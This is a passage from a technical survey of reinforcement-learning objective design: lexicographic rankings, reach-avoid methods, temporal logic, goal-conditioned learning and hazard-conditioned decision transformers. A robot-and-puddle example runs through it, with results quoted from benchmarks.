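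Under a ranking, even a tiny loss on the first aim outweighs any gain on the second, as the four routes across the slippery floor show. If avoidance comes first, the robot stays at the door. It rejects the detour, which docks 40% of the time with a 2% chance of getting wet, and it would also reject a route that always docked with a one-in-a-million chance of getting wet. If docking comes first, the robot takes the direct route, where it docks 95% of the time and gets wet 40% of the time, and it would do so even if another route docked 94.9% of the time and never touched the water.

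In both cases the lower aim has no influence, because no two routes tie on the higher one. Exact ties are common in puzzles with a few states but rare when an agent estimates probabilities from experience. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that rankings suit only aims that nobody should trade off, and that such aims may be uncommon in practice. One candidate they suggest is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox. A ranking also makes sense when ties are common, such as when many routes are certain to reach the goal and the designer wants the quickest.

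### Slack

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) argue in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* that a strict ranking can be too rigid, because it may stop the agent from accepting a minimal risk for a large saving in cost. They soften the ranking with *slack*, an amount by which the agent may fall short of the best possible result on one aim to do better on the next. They tested the idea on semi-autonomous driving. The table applies slack to the robot, which here must choose one fixed route.

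| First aim | Slack, in percentage points | Route | Chance of docking | Chance of puddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the puddle | 0 | Stay | 0% | 0% |
| Avoid the puddle | 2 | Detour | 40% | 2% |
| Avoid the puddle | 20 | Middle | 60% | 20% |
| Reach the dock | 0 | Direct | 95% | 40% |
| Reach the dock | 35 | Middle | 60% | 20% |
| Reach the dock | 55 | Detour | 40% | 2% |

With enough slack, the order of the aims hardly matters, and the trade-off depends on the size of the slack. When avoidance comes first, slack on this floor is the same as a budget, because the lowest possible chance of getting wet is zero. More generally, *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a result by Pineda and colleagues that a problem with budgets can be rewritten as a sequence of ranked problems with slack. Coin tosses therefore matter again when there is slack, if the robot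 may use them.

Slack has an advantage over a fixed budget when the hazard is hard to avoid. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, contrast arriving at most 20% later than the fastest possible time with arriving within 30 minutes. Heavy traffic may make the 30-minute limit impossible to meet, but the 20% limit can always be met. Likewise, if the agent gets wet at least 30% of the time under even the best policy, no policy can meet a budget of 20%, while a slack of 2 percentage points allows up to 32%.

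Slack is harder to use in a learning algorithm. According to Tercan and Prabhu, the algorithm of Wray and colleagues is guaranteed to find the intended policy only with slacks that are generally too tight to be useful. An agent allowed to give up one point at each of twenty decisions could lose twenty points in all, so limiting the total loss over a route leaves little slack for each decision.

Tercan and Prabhu use a small maze to show another way fixed thresholds fail. The agent should reach the goal and, as a second aim, avoid bad tiles. Only reaching the goal gives a reward, say 1. The standard method estimates the discounted goal reward that follows each action, and treats all actions that reach the threshold as equally good for the first aim. With a discount of 0.9 and a threshold of 1, only the final move into the goal qualifies, because the move before it is worth 0.9. Everywhere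 else, the agent takes the shortest path to the goal and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action is worth 1, since the agent could always go to the goal later, so it can avoid the bad tiles by staying where it is and never reach the goal.

Tercan and Prabhu's alternative adjusts the policy directly. It improves the most important aim that is still below its threshold, and changes the direction of each update so that it doesn't damage more important aims. In a maze where reaching the goal ranked first, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. When avoiding hazards ranked first, 7 of 10 did. This improves on the standard method, which fails on both kinds of task, but a designer would still need to train several agents and check each one.

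### When a single entry is failure

If water destroys the robot's electronics, the designer only needs to know whether the robot reached the dock dry on each crossing. A sum of penalties measures this poorly because it makes three wet moves three times as bad as one, although one is enough to ruin the robot. If the simulation lets the robot continue after getting wet, a large bonus at the dock can also cancel the penalty.

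*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* replaces the sum with a score that depends on the best and worst moments of a path. The method takes two measurements in every state *s*. One, l(s), is positive outside the target and negative inside it, such as the distance to the edge of the dock. The other, g(s), is positive inside the hazard and negative outside it, such as the depth into the puddle. The score of a path is

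V = min over τ of max{ l(s at time τ), highest g up to time τ }.

At each moment, the formula takes the larger of the current target measurement and the highest hazard measurement so far. The score is the lowest of these values. It is negative only if the robot is inside the dock at some moment and has stayed out of the puddle until then. The table shows this calculation, in metres, for a five-step path.

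| Step | l (dock) | g (puddle) | Highest g so far | Larger of l and highest g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.3 | **−0.2** |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The robot enters the dock at step 4, overshoots and rolls into the puddle at step 5. Its score of −0.2 counts as a success because it got wet only after arriving. If it had also dipped 10 centimetres into the puddle at step 2, the highest g would have been at least 0.1 from then on, and nothing the robot did afterwards could have brought the score below zero. The lowest number in the last column would have been 0.1, which is a failure.

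A learning algorithm needs a rule that links each state's value to the next. Here it is

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } },

where s′ is the state that follows the best action. Working backwards through the table, the value at step 5 is 1.0 and the value at step 4 is max{−1.0, min{−0.2, 1.0}} = −0.2, which then carries back unchanged to the start. With the dip, the value at step 2 is max{0.1, min{2.0, −0.2}} = 0.1, and that is what carries back.

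The usual proof that learning converges requires a discount, and this rule has none. The researchers add one by treating 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends immediately:

V(s) = γ · max{ g(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } } + (1 − γ) · max{ l(s), g(s) }.

On the path without the dip, γ = 0.99 gives a starting value of −0.09, which still counts as a success. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.13 even two moves before the dock, so the calculation misses a success that is about to happen. The researchers prove that the exact solution may leave out starting points from which the agent can succeed, but never includes one from which it can't. The omissions disappear as γ approaches 1. Discounting an ordinary reward doesn't limit errors to one direction in this way. In the intersection reward that Knox and colleagues analysed, for example, the discount changed how much crash risk was acceptable.

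Neural networks only approximate the solution, so the guarantee no longer holds. The rate of false predictions of success was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, and 20% for a lunar lander. The researchers therefore advise against trusting the network's value directly. Their system runs the learned policy in a simulator to check whether it succeeds, which reduced false successes to zero for the cars but depends on the simulator being accurate.

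They also compared the new score with a sum of costs in a task where a point drifts steadily upwards and can steer left or right around obstacles. The sum worked reasonably well when the penalty for hitting an obstacle equalled the reward for reaching the target, although the paths often passed close to the obstacles. In a second layout, with two thin obstacles below the target, agents trained on the sum failed to steer round them from the central region, while those trained on the new score mostly succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours the new score, which was trained with a discount of 0.9999, while the sum was trained with 0.95. At 0.95, a reward 50 steps away shrinks to 8% of its size, which may explain part of the failure.

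### The cheapest path that succeeds

The reach-avoid value does not include how much energy a successful path uses. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) therefore looks for the path with the lowest total cost among those that reach the goal and avoid the hazard. This ranks success first and cost second. The paper assumes that each action has one certain result, so every path either succeeds or fails, and ties on the first aim are common.

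Their method, RC-PPO, adds to the state a flag that records whether the agent has ever entered the hazard and an allowance that shrinks by the cost of each step. The agent succeeds if it reaches the goal with the flag unset and the allowance not below zero. In the first stage of training, the agent practises with many starting allowances. In the second, the algorithm searches for the smallest allowance with which the agent still succeeds from a given starting state. That allowance is the lowest possible cost, and the policy that goes with it is the solution. In effect, the algorithm sets a separate allowance for each starting state, which the designer would otherwise have to guess.

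So and colleagues argue that neither weights nor an ordinary budget can do the same. In their example, an agent starts at A or B with equal probability. From A, it can reach one goal at a cost of 10 or another at a cost of 20. From B, it can reach a goal at a cost of 30 or give up at no cost. The right policy chooses the lower-cost goal from A and continues to the goal from B, for an average cost of 20. They assign a reward of 10 to the lower-cost goal from A and 20 to each of the other goals, and subtract *w* times the cost. The agent chooses the lower-cost goal from A only if *w* is above 1, and continues to the goal from B only if *w* is below 2/3, so no weight produces both choices.

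A budget of 20 on the average cost fails too. The agent earns most by taking the expensive goal from A and carrying on from B two times in three, for an average reward of 16.7 compared with 15 for the right policy. (The paper prints 23.33, apparently an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

The example depends on giving the low-cost goal a smaller reward than the others. If all three goals earn 20, any weight between 0 and 2/3 produces the right policy. So and colleagues concede that other rewards would work, but say that finding them requires knowing the best policy. That claim is too strong here, because a designer can decide to reward all goals equally without knowing which one the agent should choose. When outcomes are certain and the number of states is finite, a large enough bonus for success, equal across goals, always puts success ahead of cost.

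Their experiments are better evidence, because they test whether an agent can learn from such a reward. On six simulated control tasks, RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as the best existing methods, at up to 57% lower cost. So and colleagues also trained a standard algorithm on a grid of weights, with goal rewards from 2 to 20,000, and no setting matched RC-PPO's combination of success and cost. In one task, where a weak motor had to raise a pendulum, RC-PPO swung it back and forth to build up energy, which took longer but had a much lower cost. With heavy noise on the motor, its cost was only about 12% lower than the next lowest among methods with near-perfect success.

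If the agent cannot reach the goal, the method can also give a policy that enters the hazard the same value as one that stays out of it.

When actions have uncertain results, hardly any policy succeeds every time, and a strict ranking would favour even a tiny gain in the chance of success, however much energy it took. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, therefore minimises expected cost among policies that succeed with probability at least *p*. In states where no policy can reach *p*, the agent should maximise the probability of success, so the problem still has a solution where a plain budget would have none.

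The algorithm learns a value that provably underestimates the probability of success. Each step of delay multiplies the estimate by the discount, so with a discount of 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 200 steps gets an estimate of 13%. The algorithm corrects for this by dividing by an estimate of the shrinkage. The result is more accurate but can overestimate the probability, so the trained agent lacks the guaranteed lower bound that motivated the method.

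With *p* set to 0.5 and the same amount of training, the new algorithm succeeded in 78% of episodes on a driving task, against 62% for RC-PPO, and in 89% on an aircraft task, against 74%. On a hopping robot with noisy actions it succeeded in 94%, far above the 50% the designer had asked for. The updates push the chance of success up even where it already exceeds *p*, which probably explains the surplus and means that *p* doesn't control the success rate precisely. The hopping robot barely moved with *p* at zero. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 all gave high success at moderate cost, and values of 0.8 or more raised the cost sharply for little further success.

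### A single reward for the joint demand

Ordinary rewards can specify reach-avoid tasks, although several of these papers say they are unsuited to them. Without a time limit, a reward of 1 for reaching the dock is enough if the episode ends at the first wet tile. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, from August 2026, proves that a similar reward gives the exact probability of success when there is a time limit.

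1. Add the remaining time to the state.
2. Freeze the agent as soon as it enters the target or the hazard.
3. Pay a reward of 1 if the agent is in the target when the time runs out, and 0 at every other moment.

A frozen agent is in the target at the end only if it got there in time without entering the hazard first. Each policy's expected return is therefore its probability of success, so the reward ranks all policies correctly.

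This is compatible with the proof by Skalse and Abate that one reward can combine several returns only as a weighted sum. Here the designer has merged the two aims into a single event, so there is only one return. Preferring the policy that is more likely to succeed also satisfies continuity and independence. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%, an even mixture succeeds 50% of the time, and mixing each with a third policy in the same proportion does not change their order. The clock and the freezing supply the memory that the reward needs.

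The drawback of merging the aims is that all failures now count the same. Suppose one route succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise ends in the puddle, and another succeeds 59% of the time and otherwise runs out of time on dry floor. The first has the higher expected reward, although most owners would choose the second. An extra penalty of more than 0.025 for the puddle would reverse the order, but the designer would then be setting weights again. Safety First ranks the second route higher because it treats the puddle as infinitely worse than a late arrival.

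A correct reward can also be hard to learn from. The May 2026 paper includes a very similar reward, which pays 1 on arrival with a discount, but replaces it because an agent that rarely succeeds gets almost no feedback. The replacement gives the agent a measure of its distance from the target at every step. The table shows the share of episodes in which agents succeeded after equal amounts of training.

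| Task | Reward on arrival only | With distance to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 44% | 80% |
| Hopping robot | 32% | 94% |
| Driving robot | 45% | 78% |
| Aircraft | 47% | 88% |

The case for special reach-avoid values is therefore mainly about learning. The August 2026 paper also supplements its reward. Training relies on ordinary experience at first, then increasingly penalises estimates that violate a differential equation the true probability must satisfy.

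### Temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* is a formal language for stating joint demands, including ones more complicated than reaching one place before another. It combines "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time, such as *next*, *until*, *eventually* and *always*. The robot's task becomes "not puddle until dock", which holds if the robot is at the dock at some moment and out of the puddle at every earlier one. The requirement to fetch a parcel before docking is written "eventually (parcel and eventually dock)".

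A designer using the notation has to settle details that an English sentence leaves open. For example, the five-step path above, where the robot rolls into the water after docking, satisfies "not puddle until dock" but not "eventually dock, and always not puddle".

A program can translate any such formula about finite paths into an automaton that tracks the agent's progress, much like the reward machines described earlier. For "not puddle until dock", the automaton needs three states: under way, succeeded and failed. The designer adds the automaton's state to the agent's state. If the designer gives a reward of 1 when an episode ends with the automaton in an accepting state, the expected return is the probability that the agent satisfies the formula. Rewards can therefore express the probability of satisfying any formula of this kind, as they can for reach-avoid tasks, although the automaton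 for a long formula can be very large.

Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, require the agent to satisfy a temporal logic formula with probability 1. They rank the policies that do so by comparing costs in order of priority. Each cost can be either a total, such as energy, or the worst single step, such as the narrowest gap the robot passes through.

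When outcomes are random, an agent that tries to minimise the expected cost of its worst step has to remember the highest cost so far, which Zhang and colleagues add to the state. Suppose the next step has a cost of 2, and the worst step after that will have a cost of 0 or 4 with equal probability. The worst step overall then has a cost of 2 or 4, an average of 3. An agent that knows only the average cost of the worst later step, which is 2, would wrongly conclude that the answer is 2. The agent also needs a time limit, because lower-cost steps no longer affect the maximum after a high-cost step, and it could otherwise drive in circles for ever without adding to its cost.

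They require certainty, so their approach doesn't cover the slippery floor, where every route to the dock sometimes fails. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, drop that requirement and compute cost-optimal policies for robots whose task may turn out to be impossible to complete.

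## When the goal changes from run to run: goal-conditioned training without rewards

So far the robot has had a single dock, but a delivery robot gets a new destination on every run. If the designer wrote a separate reward for each destination, they would also have to train a separate policy for each. A *goal-conditioned policy* avoids this by taking the destination as an input along with the current state. It can learn from recordings of where the robot went, even if the recordings include no rewards.

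### Relabelling a failed run

Suppose the robot sets out from tile A for the dock. It moves east to B, north to C and east to D, then runs out of time. The robot didn't reach the dock, but the run shows how to get from A to D, and its first two moves show how to get from A to C. Hindsight relabelling turns the run into six training examples.

| Current tile | Goal, chosen afterwards | Moves left | Action to learn |
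|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | East |
| A | C | 2 | East |
| A | D | 3 | East |
| B | C | 1 | North |
| B | D | 2 | North |
| C | D | 1 | East |

A run of *n* moves gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2 examples, so 50 moves give 1,275. Every move appears in at least one of them. If the robot received a reward only at the dock, it would have received none on this run.

Leslie Kaelbling used relabelling in 1993, and a 2017 method called hindsight experience replay popularised its use with neural networks. Both recalculated the rewards as if the robot had been heading for the new goal, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning.

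### Imitating the relabelled runs

*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) dropped the reward calculation. Its method, *goal-conditioned supervised learning*, repeats four steps.

1. Choose a goal and run the current policy towards it.
2. Relabel the run with the states it actually reached.
3. Train the policy to predict each recorded action from the state, the new goal and, optionally, the number of moves left.
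4. Return to step 1 with the improved policy, and keep the old runs for further training.

The method did at least as well as two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on four of five simulated tasks, such as pushing an object with a robot arm. On the fifth, opening a door, it did slightly worse than one of the two. It learned much more slowly when all the recordings came from a fixed policy, so the repeated collection in step 4 matters.

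The method trains the agent to maximise its probability of being at the goal when time runs out, and arriving early does not count for more. Ghosh and colleagues chose this aim because relabelling cannot show that a route is the fastest. If the robot wandered for 20 moves before stopping at a tile, the recording is a perfect example of how to be there after 20 moves, but a three-move route may exist. They prove that a perfect imitator is optimal for this aim if every action has only one possible result and the recordings cover every possible action. In their experiments the agents took fairly direct routes anyway, probably because one network had to choose actions for every number of moves left.

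### Estimating where an action leads

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same recordings to estimate how likely each action is to lead to the goal. A network is trained to distinguish positive pairs, which combine a state and action with a later state from the same run, from negative pairs, which combine them with a state drawn at random from all the recordings. In positive pairs, short gaps between the two states are more likely than long ones.

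They show that the best possible network gives the score

f(s, a, g) = log [ P(g comes later, given s and a) / P(g) ].

Suppose the dock is the sampled later state for 6% of moves east from the current tile, 1% of moves north from that tile, and 2% of all moves in the data. The ratio is 3 for east and 0.5 for north, so the robot goes east. Dividing by 2% doesn't affect the choice, because it is the same for both actions.

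These probabilities describe what happened under the policies that made the recordings, so choosing the action with the best score gives roughly one step of policy improvement. Further improvement requires new recordings. One step was enough to help on a standard set of mazes for a simulated four-legged robot. In the two datasets from the largest maze, plain imitation reached the goal 32% and 37% of the time, while the contrastive method reached it 49% and 54% of the time.

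### The reward inside the method

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the probability in the numerator is an expected return. The reward at each step is 1 − γ times the chance that the next state is the goal, where γ is the discount, which also sets how quickly long gaps become less likely. The return is the goal's visitation frequency, rescaled to sum to 1 across all states. Nobody has to write this reward or calculate it during training, but the policy is still optimised for it.

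Newer methods use other rewards. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) uses a discounted reward of 1 for the first arrival at the goal. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses −1 for each step before arrival. The table shows scores for the robot's two original routes, the four-move one through the puddle and the eight-move detour, with a discount of 0.9 and a limit of ten moves for the first row. The robot stays at the dock once it arrives.

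| Reward inside the method | Through the puddle | Round the puddle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for being at the dock when time runs out (imitation) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 for each step at the dock, discounted (contrastive) | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 1 for first arrival, discounted | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| −1 for each step before arrival, discounted | −3.4 | −5.7 |

In the second and third rows, the preference for speed comes entirely from the discount. With a discount of 0.99, the contrastive scores become 0.97 and 0.93. As with the driving rewards, the discount also affects how much risk the agent accepts, so a designer who sets γ makes that choice even without writing a reward. If the short route failed one time in five, its contrastive score would be 0.58 at a discount of 0.9, still better than the detour's 0.48. At 0.99 it would be 0.78, worse than the detour's 0.93.

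*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed recordings, turns any of its tasks into an ordinary reward problem by fixing the goal and labelling the recordings with the matching reward. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) tests a reward-maximising method on 50 tasks converted this way.

 

With goal-conditioned training, the designer has no weights to balance, every recorded move provides a training example, and the user can choose the goal after training. But someone has to decide what counts as the goal. In OGBench it is a complete state, which for a walking robot includes the angle of every joint as well as its position. OGBench therefore also provides versions in which the goal contains only the parts that matter for success, such as the robot's position in a maze. A goal also has to be a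 state, so an instruction to divide time equally between three rooms can't be expressed as one.

### Learning from lucky arrivals

Suppose a path to the dock works 90% of the time, while an icy shortcut works 10% of the time and otherwise drops the robot into a ditch. In 1,000 recordings by a careless driver, the robot took the shortcut 900 times and the path 100 times. It reached the dock 90 times by each route. Relabelling treats the 810 runs that ended in the ditch as successful trips to the ditch, so they no longer count as evidence about the dock. An imitator given the dock as its goal therefore learns from 90 successful examples of each route, chooses between them equally often, and arrives 50% of the time. A million recordings in the same proportions would lead to the same policy.

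The example adapts one by Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* They study agents that take a desired return as an input, instead of a goal, and imitate the runs that achieved it. With enough data, such an imitator chooses action *a* with probability

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

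where *g* is the requested outcome and β(a | s) is how often the recordings contain that action in that state. For the path to the dock, this is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.18 = 0.5. The first factor is the problem, because it makes a bad action more likely just because the driver often took it.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the agent falls short of the requested return by at most

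ε(1/α + 2)H².

Here ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, α is the smallest share of recordings from any starting state that achieved the requested return, and *H* is the number of steps. The shortfall is zero if nothing is random. But if few recordings achieved the requested return, even a little randomness can make the guarantee useless, because luck may explain most of the successes.

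Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a gambling example with three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third also loses on average. All three appear equally often in the recorded runs. An agent that imitates the runs with a return of 1 takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17. Paster and colleagues point out that the final state of a run often depends on luck too, so the problem also affects agents that imitate how earlier runs reached a goal.

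Contrastive learning chooses correctly between the path and the shortcut because it compares the path's 90% chance of arriving with the shortcut's 10% chance. New recordings can also correct an imitator. If it makes 1,000 new attempts to reach the dock, half by each route, 450 succeed by the path and 50 by the shortcut. Trained only on those 500 successes, it would take the path 90% of the time, and about 99% after another round. An agent with only the old recordings cannot do this. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) identifies the original goal as the missing information, and adds negative feedback so that the agent also learns from missing that goal.

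ESPER, the remedy Paster and colleagues propose, groups the recordings so that knowing a run's group does not help predict how chance events turned out. It replaces each run's return with the average for its group. In the gambling example, the groups can separate the three actions, so a lucky win from the second action gets the label −2.5 instead of 1. ESPER averaged 1.0 there, 0.99 at Connect Four and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048, against a best possible average of 1 in each. Ordinary imitation averaged −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57. But ESPER needs recorded returns, so a designer who has only goals cannot use it.

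### Results from OGBench to late 2026

OGBench uses teleport mazes to test how an agent handles chance. An agent that enters a black hole comes out at one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. Other mazes test whether an agent can combine short recorded runs. If one run goes from A to B and another from B to C, but none goes from A to C, relabelling gives the imitator no example of the full trip.

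The table shows the percentage of attempts in which a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal. Park and colleagues measured the first three methods, and Bae and colleagues the last. HIQL chooses intermediate goals on the way to the final one, and Branch-aware Graph Planning (BGP) builds on it.

| Maze and recordings | Imitation | Contrastive | HIQL | BGP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, long runs | 24 | 83 | 91 | 90 |
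| Giant maze, long runs | 0 | 16 | 65 | 88 |
| Giant maze, short runs to join up | 0 | 0 | 2 | 88 |
| Teleport maze, long runs | 26 | 53 | 42 | 90 |
| Teleport maze, short runs to join up | 31 | 31 | 36 | 92 |
| Teleport maze, random exploration | 2 | 20 | 34 | 93 |

Imitation and contrastive learning are now mainly baselines. They score zero in the third row because they have difficulty joining runs, a problem that BGP and several other recent methods have largely overcome. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), for example, reports its best results on the harder mazes of this kind.

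Distant goals are also difficult, because an estimate for a long trip depends on estimates for shorter ones, and small errors build up. Jeon and Lee repeatedly split each recording in half and learn the shortest pieces first, so a trip of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds of combining instead of up to 1,024. A second training objective joins pieces from different recordings. Their method raised the best average score on the five hardest long-distance tasks in OGBench from 55 to 64. However, it assumes that each action has one certain result, which Park and colleagues warn makes agents too optimistic about lucky outcomes. Quasimetric RL, which relies on the same assumption, guided a simple moving point to its goal in 86% of attempts in the large maze, but in only 4% in a teleport maze of the same size.

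Bae and colleagues call a route that looks good because of a few lucky runs a *path mirage*. BGP finds the places where the next few steps are hardest to predict and uses them as landmarks. Before it links one landmark to another, it checks everywhere that recorded runs went afterwards and how far each of those places is from the goal. It removes the link if any of them is a dead end, then plans the shortest route along the remaining links. In the four-legged robot's teleport mazes, success averaged 91% with this rule and 44% when the links reflected distance alone.

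The rule also contains a preference about risk. According to the published formula, a single possible dead end makes the cost of a link infinite, whether the chance of reaching it is one in three or one in a million. This works well in the teleport mazes, where safe routes exist. But like a strict ranking of aims, it can rule out an excellent route because of one rare accident in the recordings.

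### The route that a goal leaves open

Avoiding dead ends does not keep the robot dry, because a puddle it can drive through isn't a dead end. None of the four rewards inside these methods depends on whether the puddle is there. The imitation objective gives the wet and dry routes equal scores, and the other three give the wet one a higher score because it is shorter. If both routes took the same time, all four would score them equally. Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *DT-JEPA* of agents that take a desired return as an input, since very different trajectories can have the same return.

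Li and Zitnik tested a goal-reaching method called WGCSL, a weighted form of the imitation described above, on their robot arm. With the smallest box, the arm reached its goal in every episode but spent 46% of its steps inside the box. AM-Lag, the multiplier method, mostly kept the arm out of the same box and still usually got it to the goal, so the arm could have avoided most of that contact. Li and Zitnik trained WGCSL with their cost function, so this is not a pure test of learning from goals alone, but they describe WGCSL as not explicitly accounting for hazards.

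Careful demonstrations can hide the problem. If a human driver always steers round the puddle, every demonstrated route from the door to the dock is dry, and a robot that imitates the driver stays dry too. But the robot hasn't learned what the driver was avoiding, so if the puddle moves onto the route, the robot drives through it.

Random recordings remove this protection. A robot that picks one of four directions at random follows the four-move wet route with probability 1/4⁴, or 1 in 256, and the eight-move dry detour with probability 1 in 65,536. The recordings therefore contain the wet route 256 times as often as the detour. An imitator that chose between just these two, without knowing how many moves were left, would go through the water more than 99% of the time.

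The type of obstacle also matters. Li and Zitnik point out that earlier work used data from simulations with solid obstacles, so no recording passed through one. A solid obstacle also blocks the agent's path, so even an agent that cares only about reaching its goal has a reason to go around. Li and Zitnik let the arm pass through the box, so their random recordings include many trips through the hazard.

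A designer with one known hazard can make the goal depend on the route by adding a flag that records whether the robot got wet, like the one RC-PPO adds to the state. The goal then becomes "at the dock, with the flag unset", and relabelling works as before, because each recording shows how to reach some tile with the flag set or unset. The flag covers only the puddle the designer defined it for. If the puddle moves between runs, the robot also needs the puddle's location as an input.

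## When hazards change too: giving them to the agent as inputs

The delivery robot's destination changes from run to run, and the puddles may move too. A user who wants to specify both just before each run needs a policy that takes hazards as an input alongside the goal. Li and Zitnik built one, the Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer (RADT), and trained it on recordings of random movement. RADT has no reward to maximise or budget to keep to, but it must still choose between a short route through a hazard and a long one around it.

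### Five requirements and two earlier methods

Li and Zitnik list five properties that they want in an agent for reach-avoid tasks.

1. It learns from existing recordings, because practising near real hazards could do irreversible harm.
2. It can learn from poor recordings, in which the agent misses the goal or passes through hazards.
3. The user can name any goal after training.
4. The user can name any hazards after training, whatever their number, position and size.
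5. Nobody has to write a reward or cost function.

They describe the list as an ideal that not every task requires. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, have many good demonstrations and may not need the second property.

The closest earlier work is *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy* (Cao, Yan and colleagues, 2024). Its method, RbSL, learns one policy that heads for the goal and a recovery policy that steers away from obstacles. A separate network predicts the cost of each action the goal policy proposes, and the recovery policy takes over if the prediction exceeds a limit. In one test against the multiplier method AM-Lag, a simulated arm had to carry an object past an obstacle, and half of the training data came from an expert. RbSL succeeded in 94% of episodes with an average cost of 1.4, within the limit of 1.5, while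 AM-Lag succeeded in 86% with an average cost of 4.3.

Both methods include the obstacle's position in the state, but its size appears only in the cost function. If the obstacle doubles in width after training, the agent's input stays the same, and the agent keeps the distance that suited the old obstacle. The length of the state also fixes the number of hazards. In Li and Zitnik's mazes, the agent's position and velocity take up four numbers and each hazard takes up two. An agent trained with three hazards therefore has ten inputs, with no room for a fourth.

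These limits come from how Cao and colleagues arranged the inputs, so a designer could add each obstacle's size to the state and leave spare inputs for more obstacles. The multiplier also works with varied hazards. When Li and Zitnik trained all three methods on hazards that varied in number, position, shape and size, AM-Lag reached the goal in every episode and spent 3.8% of its steps in hazards. RADT reached the goal in 99% of episodes and spent 2.1% of its steps in hazards, while RbSL reached the goal in only 41%.

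### Labelling every run twice

A decision transformer is a network like those behind chatbots, but it continues a sequence of states and actions instead of words. RADT's sequence begins with a *prompt* containing a success label, the hazards and the goal, separated by markers. Each hazard is a box, described by its lowest and highest coordinate in every dimension, and the prompt can hold any number of boxes. The label is 1 if the run that follows stays out of every box and 0 if it enters one. Training uses both labels, but the label is always 1 once the agent is in use.

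Random recordings come with no hazards that the agent was trying to avoid, so Li and Zitnik add them afterwards.

1. Treat the last state of the run as its goal.
2. Draw boxes of random size and position, check whether the run enters any of them, and set the label.
3. Copy the run and keep redrawing the boxes until the copy has the opposite label.

In the earlier run, the robot went east from tile A to B, north to C and east to D. It did not enter E, the next tile east of B.

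| Copy | Goal | Hazard drawn afterwards | Label | Actions to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | D | E | 1 (avoided) | East, north, east |
| Duplicate | D | C | 0 (entered) | East, north, east |

The original is now an example of how to reach D without touching E, although the robot was moving at random.

The pairing matters because a run that hardly moves will miss most boxes. If each run had only one label, too many of the runs labelled 1 would be ones that barely moved. With pairs, every run appears once under each label, so the network can use the label only by comparing the path with the boxes.

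The label also corrects the bias of random recordings towards short routes. Whenever the puddle is one of the hazards drawn, runs that cross it are labelled 0, so a robot that imitates only the runs labelled 1 learns to take the detour.

During training, RADT predicts the recorded action at each step and whether the current state is inside a hazard. A weight α balances the two prediction errors. For the robot arm, Li and Zitnik improved on random placement by putting boxes inside bends in the recorded path, so that the arm seems to have gone round each box on purpose.

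### A robot arm and a growing box

Li and Zitnik trained RADT on boxes up to 0.16 wide and then tested it on wider ones without further training, but they retrained AM-Lag for each width. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Box width | RADT: steps inside the box | RADT: reached the goal | AM-Lag: steps inside the box | AM-Lag: reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 4.9% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 95.0% |
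| 0.18 | 10.7% | 97.8% | 11.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.20 | 16.4% | 98.3% | 25.5% | 95.5% |
| 0.22 | 24.7% | 98.9% | 38.7% | 94.4% |
| 0.24 | 40.9% | 100% | 45.7% | 96.4% |

At the training width, AM-Lag avoided the box better and RADT reached the goal more often, so the choice depends on the user's priorities. RADT was better on both scores at every larger width, although the difference at 0.18 is negligible. The paper's headline result, a 35.7% reduction in time inside the hazard, was measured at a width of 0.20.

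RADT reduced the time the arm spent in the box even at the largest width, where the box covers much of the direct path. The arm spent 41% of its steps inside, compared with 94% when Li and Zitnik removed the hazards from the prompt.

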